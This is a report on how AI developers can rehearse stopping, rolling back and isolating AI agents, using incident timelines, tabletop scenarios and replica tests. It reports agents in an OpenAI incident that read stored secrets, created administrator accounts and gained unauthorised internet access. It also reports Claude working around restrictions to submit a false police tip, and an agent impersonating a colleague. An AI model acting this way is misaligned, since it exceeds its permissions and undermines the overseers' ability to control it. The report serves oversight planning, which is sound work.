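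Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found evidence connecting the runs to Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

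The stop began five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The delay gave the agents time to acquire access they could have used to interfere with the response.

However, measuring the response time from 19 July leaves out earlier warnings. On 27 June, responders to another alert correctly traced unusual activity to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Responders took the affected service offline the next day, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access as early as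 late May, but that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand their significance.

The stop began 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the observations in May. Triage accounts for most of the delay on either count, because OpenAI had the warnings but staff failed to recognise how serious they were. Better detection would have helped in July, and OpenAI believes its newer monitoring would have done so. But on 27 June, a person with a correct account of the activity's source still decided to let it continue. A drill that begins with an obvious emergency would not test that kind of decision.

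OpenAI took much longer to finish the shutdown than to start it. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July, it found and shut down another low-traffic copy from the same family, which it calls a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training). This last known shutdown came almost ten days after responders began, and six days after the report that everything had stopped. A complete register of copies would have let the team check that report on the day.

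OpenAI now gives responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. This limit applies only to the most severe alerts and starts when the company pages someone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a separate goal of issuing the alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. Even if everyone meets both targets, up to an hour can pass before anyone begins the pause, and the activity may have started well before the monitoring caught it.

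If responders had applied the pause rule to the alert of 19 July, they would have started the pause by 12:33 UTC, about five hours earlier than they did and two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe. The rule might not have applied on 27 June either, when responders rated a real problem as minor. The rule removes the temptation to keep investigating while a severe alert stays open, but it depends on a person or system classifying the alert correctly. OpenAI could plant alarms to test whether staff follow the rule.

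OpenAI is working towards autonomous shutdown by building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, and to end them automatically if the people it pages don't respond promptly. It estimates that the monitoring behind these plans needs computing equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored, although the amount varies widely.

OpenAI's two-week training pause was a slower, more deliberate stop. It covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company did so because of the Hugging Face incident and evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. According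 to Fortune, the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached that level.

This kind of commitment can speed up a decision by settling it in advance, but the dates make it hard to tell whether it did so here. OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended. If so, training had stopped by 4 August, before the determination. The incident or the early test results may have prompted the pause without the formal trigger.

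Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted a broad class of research work, including any run of a frontier model that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted the work gradually, reviewing each workload separately before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause, as was much of the research on Astra. None of this work served customers, so the response and the pause are weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if stopping meant switching off ChatGPT.

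### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Some harmful actions are complete before a stop control could help. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

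In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Detection probably took most of that time, but the two months also include the time Anthropic took to investigate and notify the police.

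A faster shutdown switch would not have helped in this case, because submitting a form takes moments. Earlier detection could have prevented similar actions and let Anthropic withdraw the tip sooner. Requiring human approval before Claude submitted anything to an outside site could have kept the tip from being sent.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble. This broad isolation made its testing somewhat less realistic, but no customer lost a service. Because the suspension came after the harm, it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could isolate an agent it had caught in the middle of an action.

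### When engineers cannot use the controls

Two infrastructure failures show that carrying out a fix can be the slowest part of recovery, even when engineers know exactly what to do. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora failed for several hours. OpenAI's incident report traced the failure to a new service for collecting measurements from its machines. In most of the large clusters, the service sent more requests than the control plane, the software that manages each cluster's machines, could handle.

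Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 pm Pacific Time, and they identified the cause within minutes. They only needed to remove the new service, but they had to do it through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. Several groups worked in parallel to reduce the load by shrinking clusters, blocking other requests and adding capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. Engineers spent nearly all of the four hours and 25 minutes between the alerts and full recovery carrying out the fix.

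OpenAI had tried the new service on a practice cluster the day before without seeing the problem, because only clusters above a certain size were vulnerable. For the same reason, a stop control could pass a test on a small copy of a system and fail on the live one. After the outage, OpenAI promised to give engineers emergency access to the control plane under heavy load.

The same fault could do more damage during an emergency stop. Running copies of a model can often continue for a while without the control plane, so engineers could lose the ability to stop agents that were still working. The outage doesn't show that this would happen with OpenAI's current systems, but a drill could test for it by making the usual management tools unavailable before the order to halt is given.

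Google Cloud had a working switch to disable the code behind its June 2025 outage, but still needed hours to recover fully. Engineers had added the code to Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their limits. They had included the switch, which Google's incident report calls a "red button", with the new code. On 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields spread around the world within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly.

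Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready to deploy about 25 minutes after the start and finished deploying it within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then began to recover. In Google's largest affected region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

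The switch existed, but engineers took about half an hour to prepare and deploy it once they knew they needed it. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the company's first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began. An AI developer that relies on its own cloud services to contact customers or partners could have the same problem.

Both companies were trying to restore a service, and neither was dealing with software that might resist. Their recovery times are useful mainly as a warning about the tools a halt depends on.

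The table compares the events. Where the starting point is open to dispute, it gives more than one.

| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Government call, 1 pm ET; written order, 5:21 pm ET | One customer's API access ends, 9:59 pm ET | 8 h 59 min; 4 h 38 min | Probably decision |
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Release complete, 25 April | Rollback complete, about 29 April | About 4 days | Detection and triage |
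| Hugging Face incident, start of the stop | Earlier alert, 27 June 2026; later alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | Responders begin stopping test runs, 17:37 UTC on 19 July | 22 days; 5 h 34 min | Triage |
| Hugging Face incident, last known copy | Responders begin stopping test runs, 19 July 2026 | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | About 10 days | Execution and verification |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Claude submits the tip | Anthropic detects and reports it | About 2 months | Probably detection |
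| OpenAI outage, 11 December 2024 | Alerts, 3:13 pm PST | Last cluster recovers, 7:38 pm PST | 4 h 25 min | Execution |
| Google Cloud outage, 12 June 2025 | Crashes begin | Red button fully deployed; slowest region recovers | Within 40 min; up to 2 h 40 min | Execution |

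## Tabletop exercises: rehearsing the decision to stop

Anthropic probably spent far longer deciding to withdraw Fable 5 than switching it off. OpenAI's responders correctly traced suspicious activity to its hacking tests three weeks before they began stopping the tests. A faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little time in either case, because the slow part was human judgement. A developer can rehearse that judgement in a tabletop exercise without touching a machine. The exercise covers questions that no technical test can settle: who may order a stop, on what evidence, who stands in when that person is unreachable, and what happens when commercial and safety staff disagree.

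### Who may order a stop

Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing incidents in which an AI system escapes human control, notes that very little work covers what to do after an escape. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. The study recommends that developers write escalation protocols and train staff in them regularly.

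OpenAI has since set itself one threshold with its 30-minute pause rule, but only for the most severe alerts. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, with no sign of lost control in research, testing or live use. A developer could attach a stop control to each higher level, then use a tabletop exercise to check whether its staff assign the same level to an alert. The facilitator describes the alert, and everyone writes down a level before anyone speaks. If the answers range from 1 to 4, the thresholds aren't clear enough to use.

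A developer also needs a sheet of decision rights. The table gives an invented example for the service described earlier, with 2,000 agents.

| Stop | Who may order it alone | Stand-in | Sufficient evidence | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or account, or slow all agents | On-call engineer | Next engineer on the rota | Any alert that nobody has explained | The engineer and a member of the safety team |
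| Pause all agents | On-call incident lead | Head of security, then head of safety | An alert still unexplained after 30 minutes, or the same behaviour in a second agent | Heads of safety and engineering together |
| Withdraw the model on every route | Chief executive | Either of two named deputies | Credible evidence of serious harm, or a pause that has not held | Chief executive, with the head of safety's written agreement |

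One person can stop the agents, but restarting them takes two, because a needless pause usually interrupts service for only a few hours, while an agent can do permanent damage in that time. Commercial staff may reasonably object that a safety team that can pause agents this easily will do so too often, so the developer should log every pause and review the needless ones. Requiring the head of sales to agree first would be worse, because that person could then veto a stop in the cases where it would cost the most. If staff can't agree on how much to stop, a workable rule is that the narrower stop takes effect at once and the chief executive or a deputy has 20 minutes to decide on the wider one.

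Some people with relevant evidence will not be listed on the sheet. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a developer whose leaders fear that holding back a powerful model would let a less careful competitor overtake them. A few employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The sheet should include the name and number of someone such employees can call, and one participant in the exercise can play one of them. This role is realistic because OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release.

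### Running the exercise

The planners begin with an objective that the exercise could fail to meet. For example, within 45 minutes of the first alert, a person with authority decides whether to pause all agents and can state the evidence for the decision. An objective such as "Discuss our shutdown plan" is too loose. Grance and colleagues advise writing the evaluation criteria beforehand, so that the note-taker knows what to record.

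CoSN (2025), an association for technology staff in American schools, recommends inviting lawyers, communications staff, executives, heads of business units and outside vendors to a tabletop exercise, as well as technical experts. For an AI developer, this means on-call engineers, safety staff, the executive who can withdraw a model and at least one deputy, a lawyer, a communications officer, whoever manages the largest customers, and someone from a cloud partner. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds that players must have the authority to speak for their organisation. The cloud partner should therefore send a manager who can order its engineers to cut off a model, rather than a sales representative. The people who write the scenario shouldn't play, because they know what will happen.

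CISA suggests starting to plan an exercise at least three months ahead. Much of that time goes on getting senior people into one room, but the scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a long, detailed story tend to dissect it and neglect the objectives. Simon had a similar experience at the University of Michigan, where some participants in the first session felt they had got lost in the details. For the second, the organisers defined the problems more clearly and left out the university's procedure for communicating during major incidents. An AI developer can leave out most of the technical background but not communications, since calls from customers and officials are part of what makes the decision hard.

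During the exercise, a facilitator reads out the injects and asks who would do what. Grance and colleagues suggest seating people away from their teammates to encourage them to think independently. This also makes it harder for a junior engineer to glance at the boss before answering. The facilitator should ask which AI tools the responders would use to investigate, because at an AI company some of those tools may run on the model under suspicion.

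A timekeeper notes when somebody first proposes a stop, when the person with authority to order it has been briefed, when that person gives the order, and when whoever must carry it out repeats it back. A long gap between the proposal and the briefing means the facts reach the decision-maker slowly. If the gap falls between the briefing and the order, the decision-maker hesitated or the rule was unclear. These times cover only triage and decision. A tabletop can't measure detection, execution or verification.

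Straight after the exercise, the facilitator holds a debrief, or hot wash, in which participants assess what went well and badly. The after-action review follows. Under CISA's timetable, a draft takes three to four weeks, a meeting to agree on it takes place in the fifth or sixth week, and the final version is due within two weeks of that meeting. Each repair gets an owner and a deadline. The company may have replaced the model by then, so someone should correct small errors, such as a wrong telephone number, the same day. Simon's team skipped the formal review and discussed the results at a team meeting. This was enough for a team examining its own plans, but it left no record for an outsider to check.

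### Exercises held so far

Most published exercises on AI emergencies have cast the participants as government officials. The earliest notable exercise took place in June 2024, when CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir also sent people. Participants worked through a cyberattack involving an AI system, but CISA kept the details private. A CISA official said that the exercise helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organisations. A developer could reasonably want the same from a session with its cloud partners. But the AI system was apparently the target of the attack, and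 nothing public suggests that anyone had to decide whether to stop it.

The scenario closest to a developer's own emergency was played out in Washington on 8 April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, then signs of foreign interference, and then hints that China might have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. Participants played foreign powers and US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and had to act before they could verify the intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a manual to cover every case. The institute gives no timings or decisions, so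 the exercise is better evidence of how unprepared people felt than of what they would do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced it to AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading around the world.

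The response participants favoured depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to act assertively to deter further moves if China was responsible, but to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. Because they could not do both, some looked for "no-regret" actions that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a plan, prepared before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down affected systems, and thought the United States had none.

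The idea of no-regret actions also suits AI developers. When an agent misbehaves, the cause might be a bug, a malicious customer, an outside attacker or the model itself, and responders can lose hours working out which. Saving the logs, freezing the agent's credentials and slowing its actions make sense in all four cases. A team can agree on a list of such actions in advance and start on them before it knows the cause.

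Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. This mix suits Smith and colleagues' aim of exploring a poorly understood problem, but the results are weaker evidence of how actual cabinet members would behave.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The scenario is less relevant here because stopping a model would do little about a virus that was already spreading. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is more useful. It covers one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen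 to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members at each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

Without agreed triggers, the officials debated what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. Somani and colleagues had found this gap on paper a year earlier. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. And because their government had publicly backed FlowGPT, acting against it meant admitting a mistake. The same problems could arise inside a company, where a safety team may depend on the product team's account of a fault, and the executive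 who can withdraw a model may have promised it to investors.

AI companies hold their own exercises but reveal little about them. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through scenarios for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is mainly about educating members of Congress. The companies may also rehearse shutdowns, but this planning is not evidence that they do.

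### A scenario in five injects

This scenario uses the same invented service. Its 2,000 agents each take one action a minute, they reach users by three routes, and two hospitals depend on them. The developer has decided it could check and reverse at most 20,000 actions. It is Friday afternoon, and the chief executive is on a flight until seven. The facilitator keeps a running total of the agents' actions on a whiteboard.

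At 4:00 pm a monitoring tool issues a medium-level alert that one agent has read a file of passwords its task did not require and has contacted an unfamiliar server. The on-call engineer has to decide whether to act before understanding what has happened. At full speed the agents will reach the 20,000-action limit by 4:10. If the engineer slows them all to a tenth of their normal rate at 4:05, when they have taken 10,000 actions, they will add only 200 a minute and reach the limit at 4:55. Some engineers will say they want to ask someone first, and the timekeeper should note whom they ask and how long the answer takes.

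At 4:15 the company's log-reading assistant suggests that the alert is a false alarm. A software update on Thursday changed where agents look for their settings, which would explain why one opened the file. An engineer finds this convincing, but it doesn't explain the unfamiliar server, and the assistant runs on the model under suspicion. The team must decide who may close the alert and what evidence that person needs. A good answer includes a check that could disprove the explanation, such as whether agents without the update behave the same way, and keeps the agents slowed in the meantime. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the model has won employees' trust with useful ideas and gives its allies persuasive arguments against their more cautious colleagues. A second opinion from a different source is worth getting even if nobody on the team believes that this is happening.

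At 4:30 one of the hospitals calls. Its agents prepare medication lists for patients going home, the evening shift is short of staff, and nobody there has used the manual procedure for months. Meanwhile, monitoring has found eleven more agents contacting the same server, two of them on the hospital's account. The incident lead now has grounds to pause everything, and the team must decide whether to exempt the hospital. An exemption would leave two suspect agents with access to patients' records, but a pause could delay people's medicines. The team might move the hospital to the fallback model, if somebody can confirm that it doesn't share the fault. The head of sales should argue for the customer as forcefully as in real life, and the head of safety should argue back. If they haven't agreed after ten minutes, the facilitator asks what the sheet of decision rights requires.

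At 4:50 a woman who says she is a senior government official rings the communications officer. She wants the model withdrawn from all users within 90 minutes and won't explain why, similar to a call Anthropic reported receiving in June 2026. The team has to decide whether the demand changes what it should do now, and who will answer it. The lawyer should ring back on a published number, since an attacker could make the same call, and ask whether this is a request or an order and under what law. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty instruments on AI, finds no halting provision in several of them. The official may also know something the company doesn't, perhaps from a victim, so someone should ask her what she has seen. The engineers should keep working while the lawyers talk.

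By 5:20 a deputy has ordered a full halt. (If nobody has done so, the facilitator announces that it happened at 5:05.) The control panel shows no agents running, but the cloud partner still counts 40 active sessions, and somebody has just used a password that the team thought it had revoked. The team must decide whether to cut the partner's network connection, which would disconnect other customers too, and who has the authority to declare the stop complete. The communications officer has a notice ready saying the service is suspended. Under the pass criterion given earlier, any agent the team cannot account for counts as running, so the officer must delay the notice or claim less in it.

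If a cautious team pauses everything at 4:01, the facilitator can continue the exercise by using the next two injects as pressure to restart. The false-alarm theory becomes a reason to resume, and the hospital wants its agents back. The official's call then tests whether the team is also ready to withdraw the model from everyone who uses it for something else.

### What the room leaves out

People in a tabletop exercise tend to assume that the controls work. Someone says "We'd revoke the credentials", and the discussion moves on as though it had happened. Simon's team chose not to use dice to decide whether an action succeeded, because in reality they would have to keep going until it did. That is reasonable for recovery, where a team can keep trying until the service returns. In a shutdown, however, the agents continue to act during every failed attempt, so the planners should decide beforehand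 that one or two controls will fail.

The facilitator can also ask for proof. When an engineer offers to halt the agents, the facilitator asks them to show the exact command, without running it, and to show that their account has permission to use it. A participant who would call the cloud partner places a real call to its emergency line, after the planners have warned the partner to expect a test. A deputy who claims authority produces the document that grants it. The after-action review can then give specific results, such as "six of nine contacts answered within five minutes" instead of "the team escalated to partners". A correct command may still fail on the live system, as OpenAI's engineers found in December 2024 when they couldn't reach the software that managed their machines.

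Tabletop exercises can also lack the time pressure that makes a stop hard. In RAND's robot scenario, a week passes between turns. CISA describes a tabletop as "stress-free" and encourages players to reach decisions without time pressure, which suits a discussion of policy. A developer can restore the pressure by playing the Friday scenario in real time, since it takes 80 minutes up to the last inject and fits easily into CISA's four-hour agenda. If finding a telephone number takes six minutes, the agents have six more minutes to act, and nobody should fill the silence with a new inject.

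The cost of stopping is the hardest thing to reproduce in a tabletop exercise. An executive can withdraw a product worth millions a day without losing any revenue, or keep it running without harming a patient or a hacked company. The finance department can supply the true revenue for each hour of downtime, and the whiteboard total gives a similar figure for the harm from continuing, but participants know that neither loss is real. They also know that they are being observed in a shutdown exercise, and will guess that they are expected to shut something down. Some scenarios should therefore end with an innocent explanation, so that a team that always stops gets some of them wrong.

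A tabletop exercise can have real consequences if it ends with a real commitment. If the executives agree during the exercise that the incident lead may pause all agents without asking them, they can sign that authorisation before they leave, and it takes effect on Monday. Reluctance to sign suggests how an executive might behave in an emergency, and it is better to have that disagreement during the exercise. A signature doesn't prove that the executives would support the incident lead afterwards, but it gives the incident lead a written authorisation to cite during an emergency.

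Confidentiality can make it harder for people outside the company to judge the result. CoSN recommends a "no blame" approach, in which the exercise tests processes rather than individuals and participants keep what happens in the room private. People speak more freely under such a rule, which helps expose problems such as a junior engineer not knowing how to reach the deputy. A developer that wants credit for the exercise can keep the names and remarks private but release the scenario, the times, the decisions and the list of repairs.

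There is also little evidence that tabletops make people better at handling emergencies. Simon's team surveyed participants in its two sessions, who gave average ratings of 4.30 (ten responses) and 4.71 (seven responses) out of 5. These ratings are high, but they measure satisfaction. A developer could get better evidence by repeating the exercise after six months with a new scenario and comparing the time from the first proposal to stop until the order was given. It could also check how many of the repairs identified in the first session had been made.

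## Parallel tests: rehearsing on a copy of the service

In a parallel test, the team runs its emergency commands on a copy while the live service keeps running. This shows whether a command works, such as one that revokes the agents' credentials, which engineers only talk through in a tabletop exercise. For a rollback, the copy is the fallback model, loaded on standby machines next to the live one. For a halt or an isolation, it is a smaller replica of the service with its own agents, scheduler and control software, which the team can switch off at any time.

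Before starting, engineers must make sure that commands meant for the replica can't reach the live service and that the replica's agents can't reach real customers. Dummy services can stand in for the hospital's records, the bank and the mail server. Engineers should stop the replica with the same controls staff would use in an emergency, changing only the address, because a test with a special script would show only that the script works.

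### A rollback test

The team first writes down the configuration it will restore. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software engineering, points out that rolling back a model may also mean rolling back the search indexes and data transformations it depends on, and treats restoration as covering the whole configuration. For the invented service with 2,000 agents, this includes the system prompt, the filters and the tool definitions. Engineers load all of it on the standby machines and record how long the service takes to give its first correct answer and to reach full capacity.

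Then they send it copied traffic. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this stage for new models, in which the system copies live requests to the candidate and records its outputs but never returns them to users. This tests the candidate on real prompt lengths and batch sizes (the number of requests a machine processes together), which a fixed set of test prompts would miss. The method works just as well for an old model being brought back, but its tool calls have to go to the dummies, or the hospital might get every order twice.

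An agent's next request depends on the last answer it received, but when the team tests the older fallback model on copied traffic, it discards that model's answers. If the fallback model needs twice as many steps to finish a task, the team won't see this in the copied requests, so the model should also complete some whole tasks by itself.

Capacity is easy to underestimate. Suppose each of the 2,000 agents sends one request a minute and a standby machine can answer 50. Forty machines look sufficient. But the older model already has customers, who send another 500 requests a minute, and the agents may resend a fifth of their requests during the switch:

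(2,000 × 1.2 + 500) ÷ 50 = 58 machines

If a test copied a tenth of the agents' traffic to five machines, each machine would easily handle its 40 requests a minute, and the team wouldn't learn that it was 18 machines short.

Customers' quotas can run out even when the developer has spare machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 has its own rate limit, separate from the one Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 share. A customer with a small quota on the older models could use it up within minutes of a rollback to them, and would pay a quarter more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for).

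Testers can use Anthropic's guide for upgrading to Fable 5.2 to list the compatibility checks needed for a rollback. On most platforms, Fable 5.2 rejects the older tool for operating a computer screen, so customers will have rewritten their agents to use the new tool, and testers need to check that the fallback model accepts it. Some agents also consult a second model, called an advisor. Fable 5.2 doesn't accept an older model in that role, so a team that rolls back only the advisor gets errors.

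Switching a conversation to an older model can cause problems that don't show up as errors. Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks, so the API drops them. The request succeeds, but Fable 5.1 continues without the earlier reasoning. Testers should therefore compare finished tasks as well as count failed requests.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API's fallback feature is triggered only when a safety classifier refuses a request. If the requested model is overloaded or failing, the customer gets the error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the refusal. Customers who have switched the feature on may therefore wrongly believe that it protects them when a model is unavailable. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to set this up themselves. The test should therefore run typical customer programs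 against a test route from which the team has withdrawn the model.

Finally, the testers check whether the safety filters work with the fallback model. A filter that screened requests to the withdrawn model might not screen requests to its replacement. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests. The testers can send both the withdrawn model and its replacement the same prohibited and harmless requests and compare how many of each get blocked.

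### Choosing the fallback model

The previous version is the obvious fallback, and OpenAI used one successfully when it rolled back GPT-4o. It is the most compatible with customers' tools, and staff still know how to run it. But it may lack safeguards that the developer added later, and it is the version most likely to share the new model's fault, especially if the developer trained the new model from it. A model from a separate training run is less likely to share the fault but also less compatible with customers' tools. A developer with enough hardware could keep both ready.

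Fallback models also retire. The AWS page *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's end of life as no sooner than 9 June 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months. A shutdown plan that names Fable 5 as the fallback needs a review well before then.

To look for a shared fault, engineers can replay the requests that exposed it and see how each candidate responds. Detecting a rare fault takes many replays. If a fault appears in one request in a thousand, a model that has it has a 74% chance of completing 300 independent replays without showing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 replays.

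Sometimes no model is a suitable fallback. O'Brien and colleagues include ordinary software and human operators among the fallbacks for safety-critical customers, and want contracts to require fallback plans. People can take part in a parallel test too. One evening shift at the hospital could prepare twenty medication lists by hand while the agents prepare the same lists. The hospital would then learn how long the manual procedure takes and how many extra staff it would have to call in. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start.

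### A halt test

For a halt test, the team might run 200 replica agents on harmless work, such as sorting dummy invoices. The replica needs busy agents, automatic restarts and working credentials for the dummy services, and it should run the current model. Anthropic observed that Fable 5.2, at higher effort settings in a coding product, started subagents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 didn't do on the same tasks. A replica still running the previous model might start no subagents, so the test wouldn't show whether the halt misses them.

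Before the stop, a tester hides some things that would survive it, say twenty. They include a job scheduled for midnight, an access token saved on a second machine, and a subagent running under an unrelated name. The people who will search for them don't know how many there are or where they are hidden.

Then someone gives the order to stop, and the testers watch it spread. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, software that sits between a company's programs and the models they call. Copies of the gateway check for new rules at intervals, and administrators can see separately which version of the rules has been saved and which is in force. Only the version in force matters in a halt. If a copy fails to load an update, it keeps the last rules that worked. This is sensible in normal operation, but if the update bans the model, that copy keeps letting requests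 through. Testers can deliberately corrupt the update for one copy and see whether anybody notices. New rules also normally start in a trial mode that measures traffic without blocking it, so a stop rule left in that mode would not block any requests.

The searchers now look for running processes, scheduled jobs and credentials that still work. On a replica they can move the clock forward to midnight and see which jobs start, which nobody would do to a live service. If they find 17 of the 20 survivors the tester hid, they have missed 15%. They could easily miss a larger share of real survivors, because the tester can hide only the kinds the tester has thought of.

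### Tasks left half done

Some agents will be partway through a task when the halt reaches them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Halting the agent after the renaming would have left the account with the wrong name, and restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have corrected it.

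Restarting an agent can be worse than leaving it stopped. If it sent a payment just before the halt and didn't receive the confirmation, it may pay again. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a fixed key to each request, which lets the bank recognise a repeat. But Wang and colleagues point out that a restarted agent writes a new request, which may not match the old key. They cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment, and another study in which restored agents regained authority they should no longer have had.

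The safe course is to ask the bank what it received and treat the payment as unknown until the bank answers. The team can practise this after the halt test. Responders use the dummy services' records to label each action that was under way at the halt as done, not done or unknown. The testers, who know what happened, then mark the labels. A confident wrong answer should lose the team more marks than "unknown".

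Actions that did go through may need a compensating action, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system that prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, and another with an "Undo Agent" that works back through a stack of executed actions. Both are hard to use during an emergency halt. An order to stop all agents also stops the undo agent, which needs credentials that the responders may just have revoked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no benchmark for reversing an action after the authority behind it has lapsed, and no figures for recovery time or recovery point objectives, so a developer will have to measure its own.

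Whether to resume the agents at all is a separate decision. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores an agent's context and environment together, then lets the agent continue with information from its earlier attempts. This helps after an honest mistake, but after a break-in the same information might reintroduce the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, so a recent checkpoint would often have already contained the fault.

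These were failed runs of research systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, and a language model annotated them, so the shares may not apply to halted commercial agents. They are still a reason to resume halted tasks only in exceptional cases. A person can finish the urgent tasks, and the rest can restart from the beginning on a model the team trusts.

### An isolation test

In an isolation test, the replica's agents keep running, and the testers have them try to contact a server outside the replica. The agents try every second by every path the testers can think of: directly, through the company's proxy, through a software download site, through a tool, and through another agent. Responders then cut network and tool access. The outside server's log shows when the last contact arrived by each path. If contact stopped after 40 seconds on four paths and after eleven minutes on the fifth,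 the time for execution is eleven minutes.

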